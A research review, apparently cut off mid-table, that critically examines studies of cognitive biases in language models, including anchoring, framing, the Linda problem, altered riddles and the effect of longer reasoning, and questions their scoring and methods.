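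The urn question has a different problem because its prompt did not let the models answer that they had no preference. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People usually prefer the known urn whether they bet on red or black. If they strictly prefer it both times, no estimate of the unknown mix can justify both choices, because red and black cannot both have less than a 50% chance. But someone who thinks the two colors are equally likely loses nothing by picking the known urn both times, so the models' perfect human-like score may come from breaking a tie.

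The framing pair has a similar scoring problem. Answers counted as rational only if the model chose the sure option both times. If it chose the gamble both times, its answers were classed as "other", even though the framing hadn't changed its choice either. Some of the decline in rational choices could therefore reflect a change in risk preference.

### Forecasts and stock charts

Bini and colleagues also ran two experiments that are less famous and closer to ordinary financial decisions. The forecasting experiment, adapted from a 2023 study by Afrouzi and colleagues, concerns a series of numbers in which each value depends partly on the one before:

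xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here μ is a constant, which the researchers set to zero, and ε is random noise. The persistence ρ determines how much of one value carries over to the next. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast for the next value is 10. People tend to forecast something higher, as if the series were more persistent than it is.

The researchers showed each model a chart of 40 past values and asked it to forecast the next two, then showed it another value and asked again, for five rounds. They used 600 series with persistence between 0 and 1. After excluding models that could not read charts, they were left with a larger and a smaller version each of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The larger models' forecasts for the next value implied a persistence close to the true one. The smaller models overestimated it, most when the true persistence was low, as people do.

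This supports the claim about beliefs, but only for the next value. When the larger models forecast five steps ahead, they overestimated persistence too. They also overestimated it for the next value when the researchers told them the type of equation behind the series, which should have made the task easier. The same information made no difference to people in the original study.

In the second experiment, from Bose and colleagues (2022), participants see a chart of a stock's prices over a year and decide how much of 1,000 units of money to invest in it. People invest more when the most eye-catching parts of the chart show good returns. Bini and colleagues showed the models charts for 1,000 stocks, four times each, and estimated how strongly this visual salience affected the investment. They report that larger models relied more on visual salience, as people do.

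Their own estimates make this less convincing. In the smaller GPT and Gemini models, salience had a negative association with investment (about −0.011 and −0.030). In the larger ones the association was still slightly negative (about −0.002 and −0.008), so they moved toward the human pattern without reaching it. Only Claude 3 Opus, at about 0.017, invested more in stocks with salient gains.

Another measure in the same analysis, how attractive a stock's past returns should look to someone who follows prospect theory, moved the opposite way. Its association with investment was about 0.084 in GPT-4o but 0.027 in GPT-4, and it also fell between the smaller and larger Claude models. By this measure the larger models' choices were less human-like, so the stock experiment only weakly supports the claim about preferences.

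### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to think of themselves as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on the preference questions and 3.3 on the belief questions. Telling the models to be an ordinary retail investor lowered rational choices by 3.9 points. These changes are small next to the 100 percent reversals in the framing pair. If the biases were only a default style of answering, an instruction might have removed them.

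On the three questions drawn from prospect theory, a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility worked no better than the single sentence. A summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, reduced rational answers by 29 points and raised human-like ones by 20. The researchers blame information overload. Describing what people do may also have made those answers more likely, despite the instruction to avoid them.

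Bini and colleagues offer two explanations for why beliefs and choices changed differently, and call both conjectures. Choices may have become more human-like because developers relied increasingly on human feedback, and beliefs more rational because more data and computing power help a model find the statistically correct answer.

Neither explanation has been properly tested. All twelve models were trained with human feedback, so the experiment cannot compare models with and without it. The rise in the certainty effect that Itzhak and colleagues found in text-davinci-003 fits the first conjecture, but that result comes from one pair of models, which may also differ in other ways. More training data would also include more discussions of Linda and the two hospitals, so better answers to those questions may not reflect better statistical reasoning.

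### Anchoring without a known answer

On the wheel of fortune question, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed no anchoring in 100 trials, while Claude 3 Opus showed it in 57 and Llama 3 70B in all 100. This version of the test was easy because the prompt contained both numbers, 10 and 65, and asked for the percentage of African countries in the United Nations after each. A model could therefore avoid showing anchoring by repeating its first answer.

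The anchoring experiment by Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, was harder to pass. They used ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 and started a new conversation for every trial. In each prompt, they asked for a random number, between 10 and 20 in some trials and between 100 and 200 in others, then asked whether John, a bartender in Memphis, had more or fewer books than that, and exactly how many he had.

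ChatGPT's estimates averaged 21 books after a low random number and 106 after a high one. Sixty people's estimates averaged 23 and 81. If the low and high numbers averaged 15 and 150, the gap between ChatGPT's average estimates was 63 percent of the gap between those numbers, compared with 43 percent for people. In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, the gap between the median estimates was 36 percent of the gap between the numbers from the wheel.

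Suri and colleagues also ran five trials of each kind on GPT-4, and the averages were 22 and 94. Five trials are too few for a firm conclusion, and the exact figure they report, 94.33, cannot be the average of five whole numbers. Still, such a large gap does not suggest that anchoring had disappeared.

The two experiments probably gave different results because only one of the questions has an answer that a model could have learned. About 28 percent of United Nations members are African, and a model that has learned this can answer without relying on the wheel. There is no correct answer to how many books an imaginary bartender owns, so the only number in the conversation has more influence on the estimate. Asking for the estimate in a separate conversation also prevents a model from copying its earlier answer.

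A third result fits neither pattern. *A Warning for AI Biases at Work*, a research summary published by the Wharton School, reports six preregistered experiments, in which the researchers fixed their plans in advance. They ran 40,000 trials on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 and GPT-4-0613. On an anchoring question about how often the stock market had gone up, GPT-4's estimates moved significantly away from the anchor, the opposite of the human effect.

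Anchoring is a difficult case for the split between beliefs and choices. Bini and colleagues class it as a belief, so it should have faded in better models, and in their test it mostly did. But the direction and size of the bias depend on the question, and a bias away from the anchor is no more rational than one toward it.

### Lives, medicines and money

The results on framing are just as mixed, even though framing effects concern choices and should have grown if choices became more human-like. Suri and colleagues asked ChatGPT how a doctor would rate a medicine on a scale of 1 to 7. When the prompt said that 70 of 100 patients had improved, ChatGPT answered 5 in all eleven trials. When the prompt mentioned only the 30 who had not improved, it answered 4 in all eleven. People gave 5.2 and 4.6. The effect is human-like and somewhat larger than in people, but it shifted a rating rather than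 reversing a choice.

The disease problem allows a more direct comparison with GPT-3. In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025) tested models they label GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for eighteen biases that matter to business managers. They posed most problems in the original wording and in two business versions, usually 30 times each. In the disease problem, neither model chose differently when the prompt described deaths instead of lives saved. GPT-4 preferred the certain option under both descriptions and in both business versions. Jones and Steinhardt had found a 49-point shift in GPT-3 for probabilities like those in the original problem, so a large human-like framing effect does seem to have disappeared on this problem.

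An earlier abstract by Chen and colleagues listed framing among the influences on ChatGPT's preferences, but the results for the disease problem do not support that for GPT-4. The Wharton figures also suggest a small effect. GPT-4-0613 chose the risky option in 3.43 percent of all framing trials. If half the trials used each description, the rates of risky choices under the two descriptions could have differed by at most about 7 points, compared with 50 in people. GPT-3.5 chose the risky option 84.93 percent of the time.

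| Test | Model | Result | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, after a low or a high number | ChatGPT-3.5 | 21 and 106 | 23 and 81 |
| Books, after a low or a high number | GPT-4 | 22 and 94 | 23 and 81 |
| African countries, after 10 or 65 | GPT-4 | no shift | 25% and 45% |
| Medicine, successes or failures | ChatGPT-3.5 | 5 and 4 out of 7 | 5.2 and 4.6 |
| Disease, certain option, lives or deaths | GPT-4 | no significant shift | 72% and 22% |
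| Money, gains or losses | GPT-4 | complete reversal | majority reverses |

GPT-4 ignored the framing when the outcomes were lives and followed it completely when they were dollars. A general rise in human-like preferences would not produce this. The model versions may differ, since Bini and colleagues list a GPT-4 that can take in 128,000 tokens (units of text) at once, which matches the later GPT-4 Turbo. The disease problem is also much more famous than the money problem, and GPT-4 may have had more training on the proper response to it.

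Chen and colleagues found one strong effect of emphasis on GPT-4's choices, in a scenario where a student hurrying to a quiz cannot remember locking the car. GPT-4 went straight to class in 3 percent of trials after a prompt to imagine the car being burgled, and in 100 percent after a prompt to imagine missing part of the quiz for nothing. Among people, the figures were 31 and 66 percent. GPT-3.5 almost always went back to the car. One would expect this kind of result if choices were becoming more human-like, though being reminded of a risk can be a fair reason to change one's mind.

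Some of the other biases in these studies are less of a problem than they seem. Suri and colleagues asked ChatGPT to imagine that it had owned a rare coin for two years, had found an identical one and was giving one of the two to a museum. It kept the old coin in 37 of 40 trials, and people did so in 34 of 40. The researchers treat this as the endowment effect, the extra value people place on what they own. But if the two coins are interchangeable, keeping either is consistent, and sentimental value is a reasonable way to choose between them.

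Chen and colleagues describe GPT-4 as irrational about gains because it chose a sure $3,000 over an 80 percent chance of $4,000. They call it rational about losses because it chose a sure loss of $3,000 over an 80 percent chance of losing $4,000. Like Itzhak and colleagues, they treat the option with the highest average payoff as the rational one, but a consistently cautious person would take the sure amount both times.

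### Questions that need a calculation

Before Bini and colleagues published their version of the split, Chen and colleagues reported in the abstract of *A Manager and an AI Walk Into a Bar* that GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on problems with well-defined mathematical solutions and more biased on problems about preferences. The two splits differ because problems with mathematical solutions are a narrower category than beliefs.

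GPT-4 did very well on problems that a formula could solve. One problem describes a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly comes back positive for 5 percent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones and 1 sick one test positive, so a positive result means roughly a 2 percent chance of disease. Only 11 of 60 people at Harvard Medical School got this right in the original study. GPT-4 got it right every time, including in versions set in a business context.

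GPT-4 did much worse on some belief questions that require logic but little arithmetic. In the Linda problem, the Wharton researchers found that GPT-4-0613 made the human error in 98.7 percent of trials, while GPT-3.5 made it in only 8.5 percent. When Chen and colleagues asked both models to rank eight statements about Linda, the models usually ranked "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". But the version of GPT-4 that Bini and colleagues tested answered correctly all 100 times.

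The history of the Linda question may explain some of the disagreement. In early tests by Suri and colleagues, ChatGPT consistently answered it incorrectly. The day after Suri posted about this on social media, ChatGPT answered correctly. The researchers suspected that it had been trained further on human feedback, so they wrote a new question about a woman reading in a café. ChatGPT judged "an artist who likes to read" more likely than "an artist" in 18 of 20 trials, while people split evenly. A model can evidently learn the correct answer about Linda and still make the same error about someone else.

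Results on Wason's card task conflict just as sharply. Bini and colleagues report that GPT-4 chose the right cards every time. Live Science's *AI is just as overconfident and biased as humans can be* quotes Chen and colleagues as finding that GPT-4 "always gave biased responses" in their test of confirmation bias, which used a four-card selection task. Both teams write "GPT-4", a name that covers several versions, so a claim that GPT-4 became rational about beliefs needs to specify at least a date and a prompt.

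A model that gives the right probability will not necessarily behave in a way that fits it. All four large models that Bini and colleagues tested gave a fair coin an even chance of landing tails after heads. Chen and colleagues asked models for a random sequence of 50 tosses and measured the correlation between each toss and the next, which should be close to zero. It was −0.11 for GPT-3.5 and −0.34 for the newer GPT-4, which means that both models switched between heads and tails too often, as people do, and GPT-4 more so.

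Up to GPT-4, newer models became reliably better at questions whose answers they could recall or calculate. For other beliefs, and for choices, the direction of change depended on the task and the model version, so the evidence does not support the broader claim that beliefs in general became more rational.

### Money and guilt in newer models

Two later studies can be used to check this on more recent models. *Money Illusion in Large Language Models* (Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione, 2025) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Money illusion means judging sums of money by their face value and ignoring inflation. The study took its questions from a 1997 study of people and asked each model each question ten times in its free chat interface, for 60 answers per question.

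One question compares two new graduates. Ann gets a 2 percent raise in a year without inflation. Barbara gets a 5 percent raise in a year with 4 percent inflation, so she gains only about 1 percent in real terms. The models chose Ann as the one doing better economically in 98 percent of answers, compared with 71 percent for people. They chose her as the happier one in only 47 percent of answers, closer to the 36 percent for people.

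Ciganovic and colleagues see money illusion in the answers about happiness. But those answers are predictions about someone else, and if large raises please real people, "Barbara" may be the correct prediction. The answers are therefore weak evidence about whether a model's own preferences are human-like.

Their question about contracts is a better test of preferences. A manager can sell computers for delivery in two years at a fixed $1,200 or at the market price at that time. The table shows how often the models and people chose the market price under three descriptions of the choice.

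| Description | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| In real terms, adjusted for inflation | 100% | 81% |
| Neutral | 72% | 54% |
| In dollar amounts | 60% | 59% |

The models' choices shifted by 40 points between the first and last descriptions, and people's by 22. Every model always chose the market price under the first description, so at least some of them changed their choice under the last. The two descriptions aren't quite equivalent, because only the first mentions that production costs will also rise with inflation. Even so, this is a large framing effect in models from 2025, and it fits the claim that models' choices can still be influenced in human-like ways.

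Other answers do not fit the division between objective and subjective questions. When asked which of several amounts best captured their "feeling" of the cost of drinking a $20 bottle of wine now worth $75, the models chose $75, the economist's answer, 97 percent of the time. Only 20 percent of people did. Conversely, the models did badly on a question about two bookstores that had sold identical books. One store had bought its copies for $20 each and sold them for $44. The other had bought its copies a year later, after 10 percent inflation, for $22 each and sold them for $45. After adjusting for inflation, both stores paid the same, so the second made the better deal, but 77 percent of the models' answers favored the first, as did 87 percent of people.

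These percentages pool six models with ten answers each, so they cannot show which models improved. Some replies also named money illusion or referred to the 1997 study.

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o-2024-05-13 with GPT-5.2-2025-12-11. Each model read simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. The incriminating evidence came first in half the trials and last in the rest. In some trials the model also had to give a rating midway. Neither the order nor the extra rating changes the evidence, so neither should change the final judgment.

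People, including legal professionals, tend to give more weight to the evidence that comes last. GPT-4o's ratings also clearly depended on the order, and the midway rating affected its final judgment too, though in a different way from people's. GPT-5.2 showed similar but weaker effects. Guilt is a matter of fact, so a rating of it is a belief, but no formula gives the right number. The improvement between the two models is what Bini and colleagues would predict for a belief, and the remaining bias is to be expected when a model cannot calculate the answer. Prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful deliberation or giving reasons did not reliably remove the effects in either model.

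## Whether later models solve the problems or recognise them

Textbooks, lecture notes and websites have discussed the Linda, taxi and bat-and-ball problems for years, usually giving the right answer along with the common mistake, and language models learn from such text. When a later model answers the original wording correctly, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model is judging better than GPT-3 did or recognising the problem and repeating the published answer.

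If a model's judgment has improved, it should stay accurate when a problem's familiar wording is changed but its structure is kept, whereas a model that relies on recognition should become less accurate and may well return to the tempting answer. A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the model relied on recognition, though, because rewriting a problem can also make it longer or vaguer.

### Renamed, disguised and altered problems

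The simplest way to make a new problem is to change the numbers and nouns, as Hagendorff and colleagues did when they replaced lily pads covering a lake with bats filling a cave. This is the weakest test, because a learned recipe such as "subtract one from the total time" still works. Passing it rules out little more than a memorized number, but failing it is more informative because a new name should not affect a model that follows the logic.

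A disguised problem puts the same calculation into a different story. *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) retells the taxi problem with a basket of 54 red apples and 6 green ones, leaving out the cab, accident and witness that would identify the taxi problem. A blindfolded man who can tell the colors apart by touch 85 percent of the time picks an apple and says it is green. The same calculation as for the taxi gives a chance of about 0.39 that he is right.

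An altered problem looks like a famous one but has a different structure and a different right answer. Binz and Schulz's question to GPT-3 about a black cab is one example, and asking when the lily pads covered a quarter of the lake would be another. Recognizing the original problem leads a model to a particular wrong answer on an altered version, whereas it can only help on a renamed or disguised one, so recognition is much easier to detect with altered problems.

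### Linda, Bob and the empty refrigerator

Renaming did lead some models into errors in 2024. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, define token bias as a predictable shift in a model's answers when someone changes words that don't affect the logic. They wrote 500 new problems of the same type as the Linda problem and put a solved example before each one. The example was either the Linda problem or the same problem about someone called Bob. The table shows how many of the new problems a model solved after one example but not the other.

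| Model | Solved only after Linda | Solved only after Bob | Accuracy lost with Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 164 | 18 | 29 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 110 | 13 | 19 points |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 18 | none |
| Claude 3 Opus | 157 | 73 | 17 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 253 | 18 | 47 points |

The name Linda evidently helped most of these models recall the right lesson. Jiang and colleagues report a consistent drop in all models, but their counts show none for GPT-4o when it answered directly. It lost about 8 points when prompted to think step by step.

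Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether the errors had disappeared. In one problem, Michelle is very hungry and finds her refrigerator empty. The model must say whether it is more likely that she will buy food or that she will buy food for a plausible reason, such as having nothing to eat. As with Linda, the longer option cannot be more probable. The researchers compared 400 such problems with versions in which the added detail was irrelevant to the story. With no solved examples to guide it, GPT-4o got 360 problems right only when the detail was irrelevant, so it must have failed at least 360 of the 400 problems in which the detail fitted.

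Jiang and colleagues present this as evidence that models rely on superficial patterns. But people make the same choice in the Linda problem, preferring the option that fits the story, so the result is also evidence that a human-like error persisted beyond that famous example. Some of the wording may exaggerate the error, since "because" in the question about Michelle could lead a reader to think it asks for the better explanation.

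GPT-4o made almost no mistakes after three solved examples, but the shorter option is correct in every problem, so the model could have succeeded by always choosing it.

Nicolas Yax and colleagues got more favorable results when they gave new versions of the CRT and Linda problems to people and a series of OpenAI models. According to their summary, *Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, the oldest models gave no sensible answers, the intermediate ones often gave the tempting answers, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better than people. This is evidence against the idea that the newest models had only memorized particular sentences, though they could still have learned a recipe that carries over to reworded problems. The questions hardest for people were not always the hardest for the models, and when the researchers retested ChatGPT and GPT-4 a few months later, the scores had changed, sometimes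 for the worse.

A third study from this period, *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, by Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi, gave seven models twelve tasks, ten times each. One task was the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door without a car and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins two times in three, although most people think it makes no difference. GPT-4 named the problem in nine of its ten answers to the classic version, but in none of its answers to a version with extra explanation.

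Such extra explanation helps people, but of the three tasks that came in both versions, only the one about a medical test for AIDS was generally easier for the models with the explanation. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that the models had seen the classic versions in training. Recognising a problem did not guarantee solving it, however. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 named the classic problem nine times out of ten, but across all twelve tasks it gave a correct and well-reasoned answer only 5 percent of the time.

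GPT-4 made the typical human mistake in only 4 percent of its answers, but about 19 percent of its answers were wrong, mostly for other reasons such as faulty arithmetic or bad logic.

### Probability problems in 2026

In June 2026, Avena and colleagues published *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, which reports results for newer models from eight developers, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. They tested each developer's model with and without a chain of thought, making 16 configurations, and asked every question four times.

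On 50 standard exercises from a university textbook, average accuracy was 0.96, and nine configurations scored above 0.99. On 20 counterintuitive problems, including the one about apples, the average was 0.59. The best configuration, GPT-5.4 with a chain of thought, reached 0.84.

The gap between 0.96 and 0.59 does not measure familiarity, because the two sets differ in difficulty and models may have seen the textbook exercises too. Some of the counterintuitive problems need long calculations. In one, two players look under 100 cups in different orders, and solvers must work out how much more likely one player is to find two heads first.

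At least one question also has a debatable answer. A thief takes two plants at random from a greenhouse with 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and Bob sees that one of the two is a petunia. The question asks for the chance that both are petunias, and the published answer is 0.5. That is right if Bob glimpsed one plant, because 50 of the other 100 plants are petunias. If he learned only that at least one was a petunia, the chance is one third, because 1,275 of the 3,825 possible pairs are both petunias. Each of the 20 problems is worth 5 points out of 100, so a few such ambiguities would matter to a model's score.

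Comparing the models' performance on well-known paradoxes and rewritten versions of them is a better test of familiarity. The models were almost perfect on the originals, except on Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group can reverse when the groups are combined. On the rewritten versions, accuracy fell by over 20 percent on average, and configurations without a chain of thought did worst. Avena and colleagues also repeated classic cognitive tests on the latest models and no longer saw the errors reported in earlier studies.

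This is decent evidence that familiar wording still helped in 2026, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Some of the stronger models named the original problem despite the disguise, so the drop may understate how much they relied on recognition. A disguise can also make a problem harder, in which case the drop would overstate that reliance. Avena and colleagues excluded their version of the two-envelope paradox from the comparison for this reason, but they did not check with human participants that the other pairs were equally difficult.

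### The golden sheep

One of the rewritten problems is a variant of the Monty Hall problem. Two doors hide sheep and the third hides a car. One sheep belongs to a billionaire who will pay a great deal to get it back, so the contestant wants this "golden" sheep instead of the car. The host cannot tell the two sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both of the other doors do. The contestant sees that it is the ordinary sheep. The question is whether it is better to switch.

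| First pick | Chance of this pick | Chance that the host then shows the ordinary sheep | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The host shows the ordinary sheep with probability 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. In two thirds of those cases the contestant already has the golden sheep, so it is better to stay:

(1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

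Several models answered that the contestant should switch, which is the right answer to the original Monty Hall problem but not to the version they were given. They did not make the usual human mistake in the original, which is to think that switching makes no difference. People who know the original might well answer the same way as these models, but the study had no human participants.

Avena and colleagues conclude that current models "are not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners". Twenty problems are too few to support such a general conclusion, particularly when the best configuration solved most of them, and developers have since released newer models. The researchers also acknowledge that models have made surprising progress in advanced mathematics. Their results are better read as a measurement of particular models in early 2026, which did noticeably worse on famous problems presented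 in a less recognisable form.

The researchers also tested how firmly the models held to their answers by adding a wrong suggestion to each counterintuitive problem. A wrong answer alone lowered accuracy by 11 percent, and a wrong answer with a faulty justification written by the researchers lowered it by 7 percent. When the faulty justification came from another model's failed attempt, accuracy fell by 34 percent. A model that had properly worked out an answer should be able to find the mistake in a bad argument, although people often fail at this too.

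### Riddles with the trick removed

In a larger study of altered problems, *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so Friday is just a day of the week. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each question ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each.

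| | Original riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| Models, correct | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People, correct | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People found the altered versions easier, so difficulty cannot explain why the models did worse on them. About 91 percent of the models' errors on these versions came from treating the problem as if it still contained a trick.

The researchers also measured how familiar each model was with the riddles by giving it the first 40 percent of each original and asking it to continue the text word for word. Some models reproduced as many as 43 percent of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Recognition would produce this pattern and better judgment would not, so it is the strongest evidence so far that recognition affects the answers of recent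 models.

This evidence still concerns riddles, which do not test judgment under uncertainty. No model used an extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation. Some altered questions are also odd enough to make a listener expect a joke, such as "What do you call a fly with wings?" The comparison with people is a little unfair because the researchers excluded human answers when the participant already knew the riddle. The models also differed greatly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and answered 91 percent of all questions correctly, so recognition misled it much less than the others.

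Earlier work on logic puzzles found similar failures. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with new answers. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often repeating the original solution. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) includes a puzzle about breeding rabbits which states that the pair is permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the number of rabbits stays the same, but a reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and used the Fibonacci sequence from the famous puzzle.

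Single examples like this cannot show how common the problem is, and neither can a set of puzzles chosen because models fail them. The people who wrote simplified puzzles for *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) were instructed to check that large models still gave the old answer, and to try another edit if the models did not. Models score low on such a set partly because the researchers selected puzzles that models fail.

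### How much familiarity can explain

Whether later models solve a problem or recognise it depends on the problem. Familiarity with the Linda problem can explain most of the improvement on it up to GPT-4o. Suri and colleagues saw ChatGPT correct its answer about Linda but still make the same mistake about a woman in a café, and GPT-4o failed at least nine in ten of the problems like Michelle's.

Memory of the original sentences explains very little of GPT-4's success on the CRT, because the model solved nearly all of the newly written items. Familiarity with the *type* of problem could explain much more, since text-davinci-003 needed only a few solved examples to do well on two of the three types. Neither Hagendorff and colleagues nor Yax and colleagues report a test with items altered so that a learned solution method would give the wrong answer.

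When Avena and colleagues rewrote famous probability problems, the accuracy of models from early 2026 fell from almost perfect to roughly four in five. Taken at face value, this means that about a fifth of the correct answers to the original problems depended on recognition. The models still solved most of the rewritten problems, so familiarity is an important part of the explanation for their success, but probably not the largest.

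To separate the two explanations properly, researchers need problems on which good judgment, recognition and the old human-like bias each lead to a different answer. The golden sheep is one, and so is the lily pad problem with a quarter of the lake. Simply removing the trick is not enough, as the bat and ball shows:

| Altered problem | Correct | Famous answer | Usual human error |
|---|---|---|---|
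| Lily pads cover a lake in 48 days; when did they cover a quarter? | 46 days | 47 days | 12 days |
| Monty Hall with a golden sheep | stay | switch | no difference |
| Bat costs $1.00, bat and ball together cost $1.10 | 10 cents | 5 cents | 10 cents |

A model with GPT-3's bias would answer correctly in the last row, as it would on the simplified problems that Hagendorff and Fabi used. A high score there would therefore not be evidence of better judgment.

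The full design would give each model the original, disguised and altered versions of the same problem, all unpublished except the original. People who had never seen the originals would answer the problems too, to check that the versions were equally hard. Researchers would also need a separate measure of familiarity, such as the completion test used for the riddles. *LogProber* (2024) describes another, which estimates from a question's own text whether it was in a model's training data. The study compared the old CRT items with the new ones by Yax and colleagues in a version of Llama that predated the new items, then deliberately trained a model on the new items.

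A training experiment could settle the question for a given model. Researchers would train one copy on the famous problems and their solutions, keep them out of another copy's training, and test both on the original, disguised and altered versions. If the training improved the model's judgment, the first copy should do better than the second on all three. If it taught the model only to recognise the problems, the first copy should do better on the originals, little better on the disguised versions and worse on the altered ones.

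## Whether longer reasoning removes framing and anchoring effects

Tests have found little sign that longer reasoning reduces anchoring, and its effect on framing seems to depend on whether a calculation can settle the question. Models that wrote out a chain of thought had done better on disguised probability problems than models that did not, and if GPT-3's errors came from answering too fast, longer reasoning should weaken framing and anchoring too. There was some reason to doubt this before those tests, because GPT-4 solved most of the Cognitive Reflection Test problems even when the researchers did not let it reason in writing.

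### How much the models actually reasoned

Kraishan published the most direct test in October 2026. Seven models answered 30 vignettes about management decisions, five for each of six biases. The vignettes come from a benchmark described in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). Each has a control version and a treatment version, which adds or changes something meant to trigger the bias, such as an arbitrary number. The models chose their answers from a scale of 7 or 11 options. Kraishan collected ten answers to every version in every condition, which took 12,350 calls.

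Kraishan tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning cannot be turned off in DeepSeek-R1 or the reasoning version of Qwen3, so Kraishan compared them with DeepSeek-V3 and the ordinary Qwen3. Those pairs also differ in training, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning.

Kraishan set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens on the reasoning, but also recorded how many tokens the models used. These are the averages:

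| Limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Only Claude's reasoning grew much with the limit, and it averaged at most 620 tokens, or a few hundred words. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero, because OpenAI's reasoning models accept only a general effort level. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limits. The experiment therefore tested the effect of short and moderate reasoning, but not of reasoning as long as 8,000 tokens.

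### The signed score

Kraishan scored each vignette with the formula

s = k × (treatment mean − control mean) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of options on the scale and k is either 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. Suppose a model picks option 5 on average in the control and option 7 after a high anchor, on an 11-point scale with k = 1. Its score is (7 − 5)/10 = 0.2. If it had moved down to option 3 instead, the score would be −0.2.

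The sign of the score gives the direction of the shift, and its absolute value, |s|, gives the size. The two have to be read separately because a model that scores 0.2 on one vignette and −0.2 on another averages zero, even though the irrelevant number changed both of its answers. Its average |s| is 0.2, which shows that the answers shifted but not in which direction. Average |s| can also overstate bias, because even an unbiased model will give slightly different averages in the two versions by chance, and these differences do not cancel out once the signs are removed.

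### No reliable decline

In all four families, the average size of the shift was slightly larger for the reasoning model than for its comparator. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 0.299 with reasoning and 0.243 without. Across the 30 vignettes, the difference was 0.031, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074. Reasoning may therefore have made no difference, but it is unlikely to have greatly reduced the overall size of the shift on these vignettes.

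The shifts also did not reliably shrink as the models reasoned more. Claude's shifts stayed about the same size from no reasoning up to roughly 800 tokens of reasoning. GPT-5.1's grew slightly, but its range of reasoning lengths was so narrow that this is effectively a comparison between some reasoning and none.

Comparing bias with reasoning length can mislead, because a model partly determines how long it reasons. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values skew their estimates, longer reasoning in Claude Opus 4.7 was associated with less bias on eight of nine estimation questions. But most models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the "bad" side of a threshold, so the first estimate could explain both the longer reasoning and the lower bias. Switching reasoning on and off, as Kraishan did with Claude and GPT-5.1, avoids this problem.

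Anchoring was the only one of the six biases that clearly went in the same direction as in humans. In the benchmark's anchoring vignettes, a manager decides what percentage of a resource to allocate, in steps of 10. The treatment version starts with a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than, say, 87 percent. The average score was 0.163, a shift of about 16 percentage points. Scores ranged from 0.11 in the reasoning version of Qwen3 to 0.20 in Claude without reasoning. But Kraishan found no reliable decline in anchoring with more reasoning.

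Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five vignettes, but the average drop was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the effect, and narrowly missed statistical significance. Kraishan contrasts this with the failure of longer reasoning, though a reduction this small would matter little in practice.

The study used only five vignettes per bias, so it could easily miss a moderate benefit for one bias. Developers have since replaced the models Kraishan chose with stronger ones.

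### Framing in reverse

The other five biases averaged below zero, meaning that the models shifted against the human direction.

| Bias | Average score | Models shifting in the human direction |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.163 | 7 of 7 |
| Availability | −0.035 | 1 of 7 |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing decision) | −0.070 | 0 of 7 |
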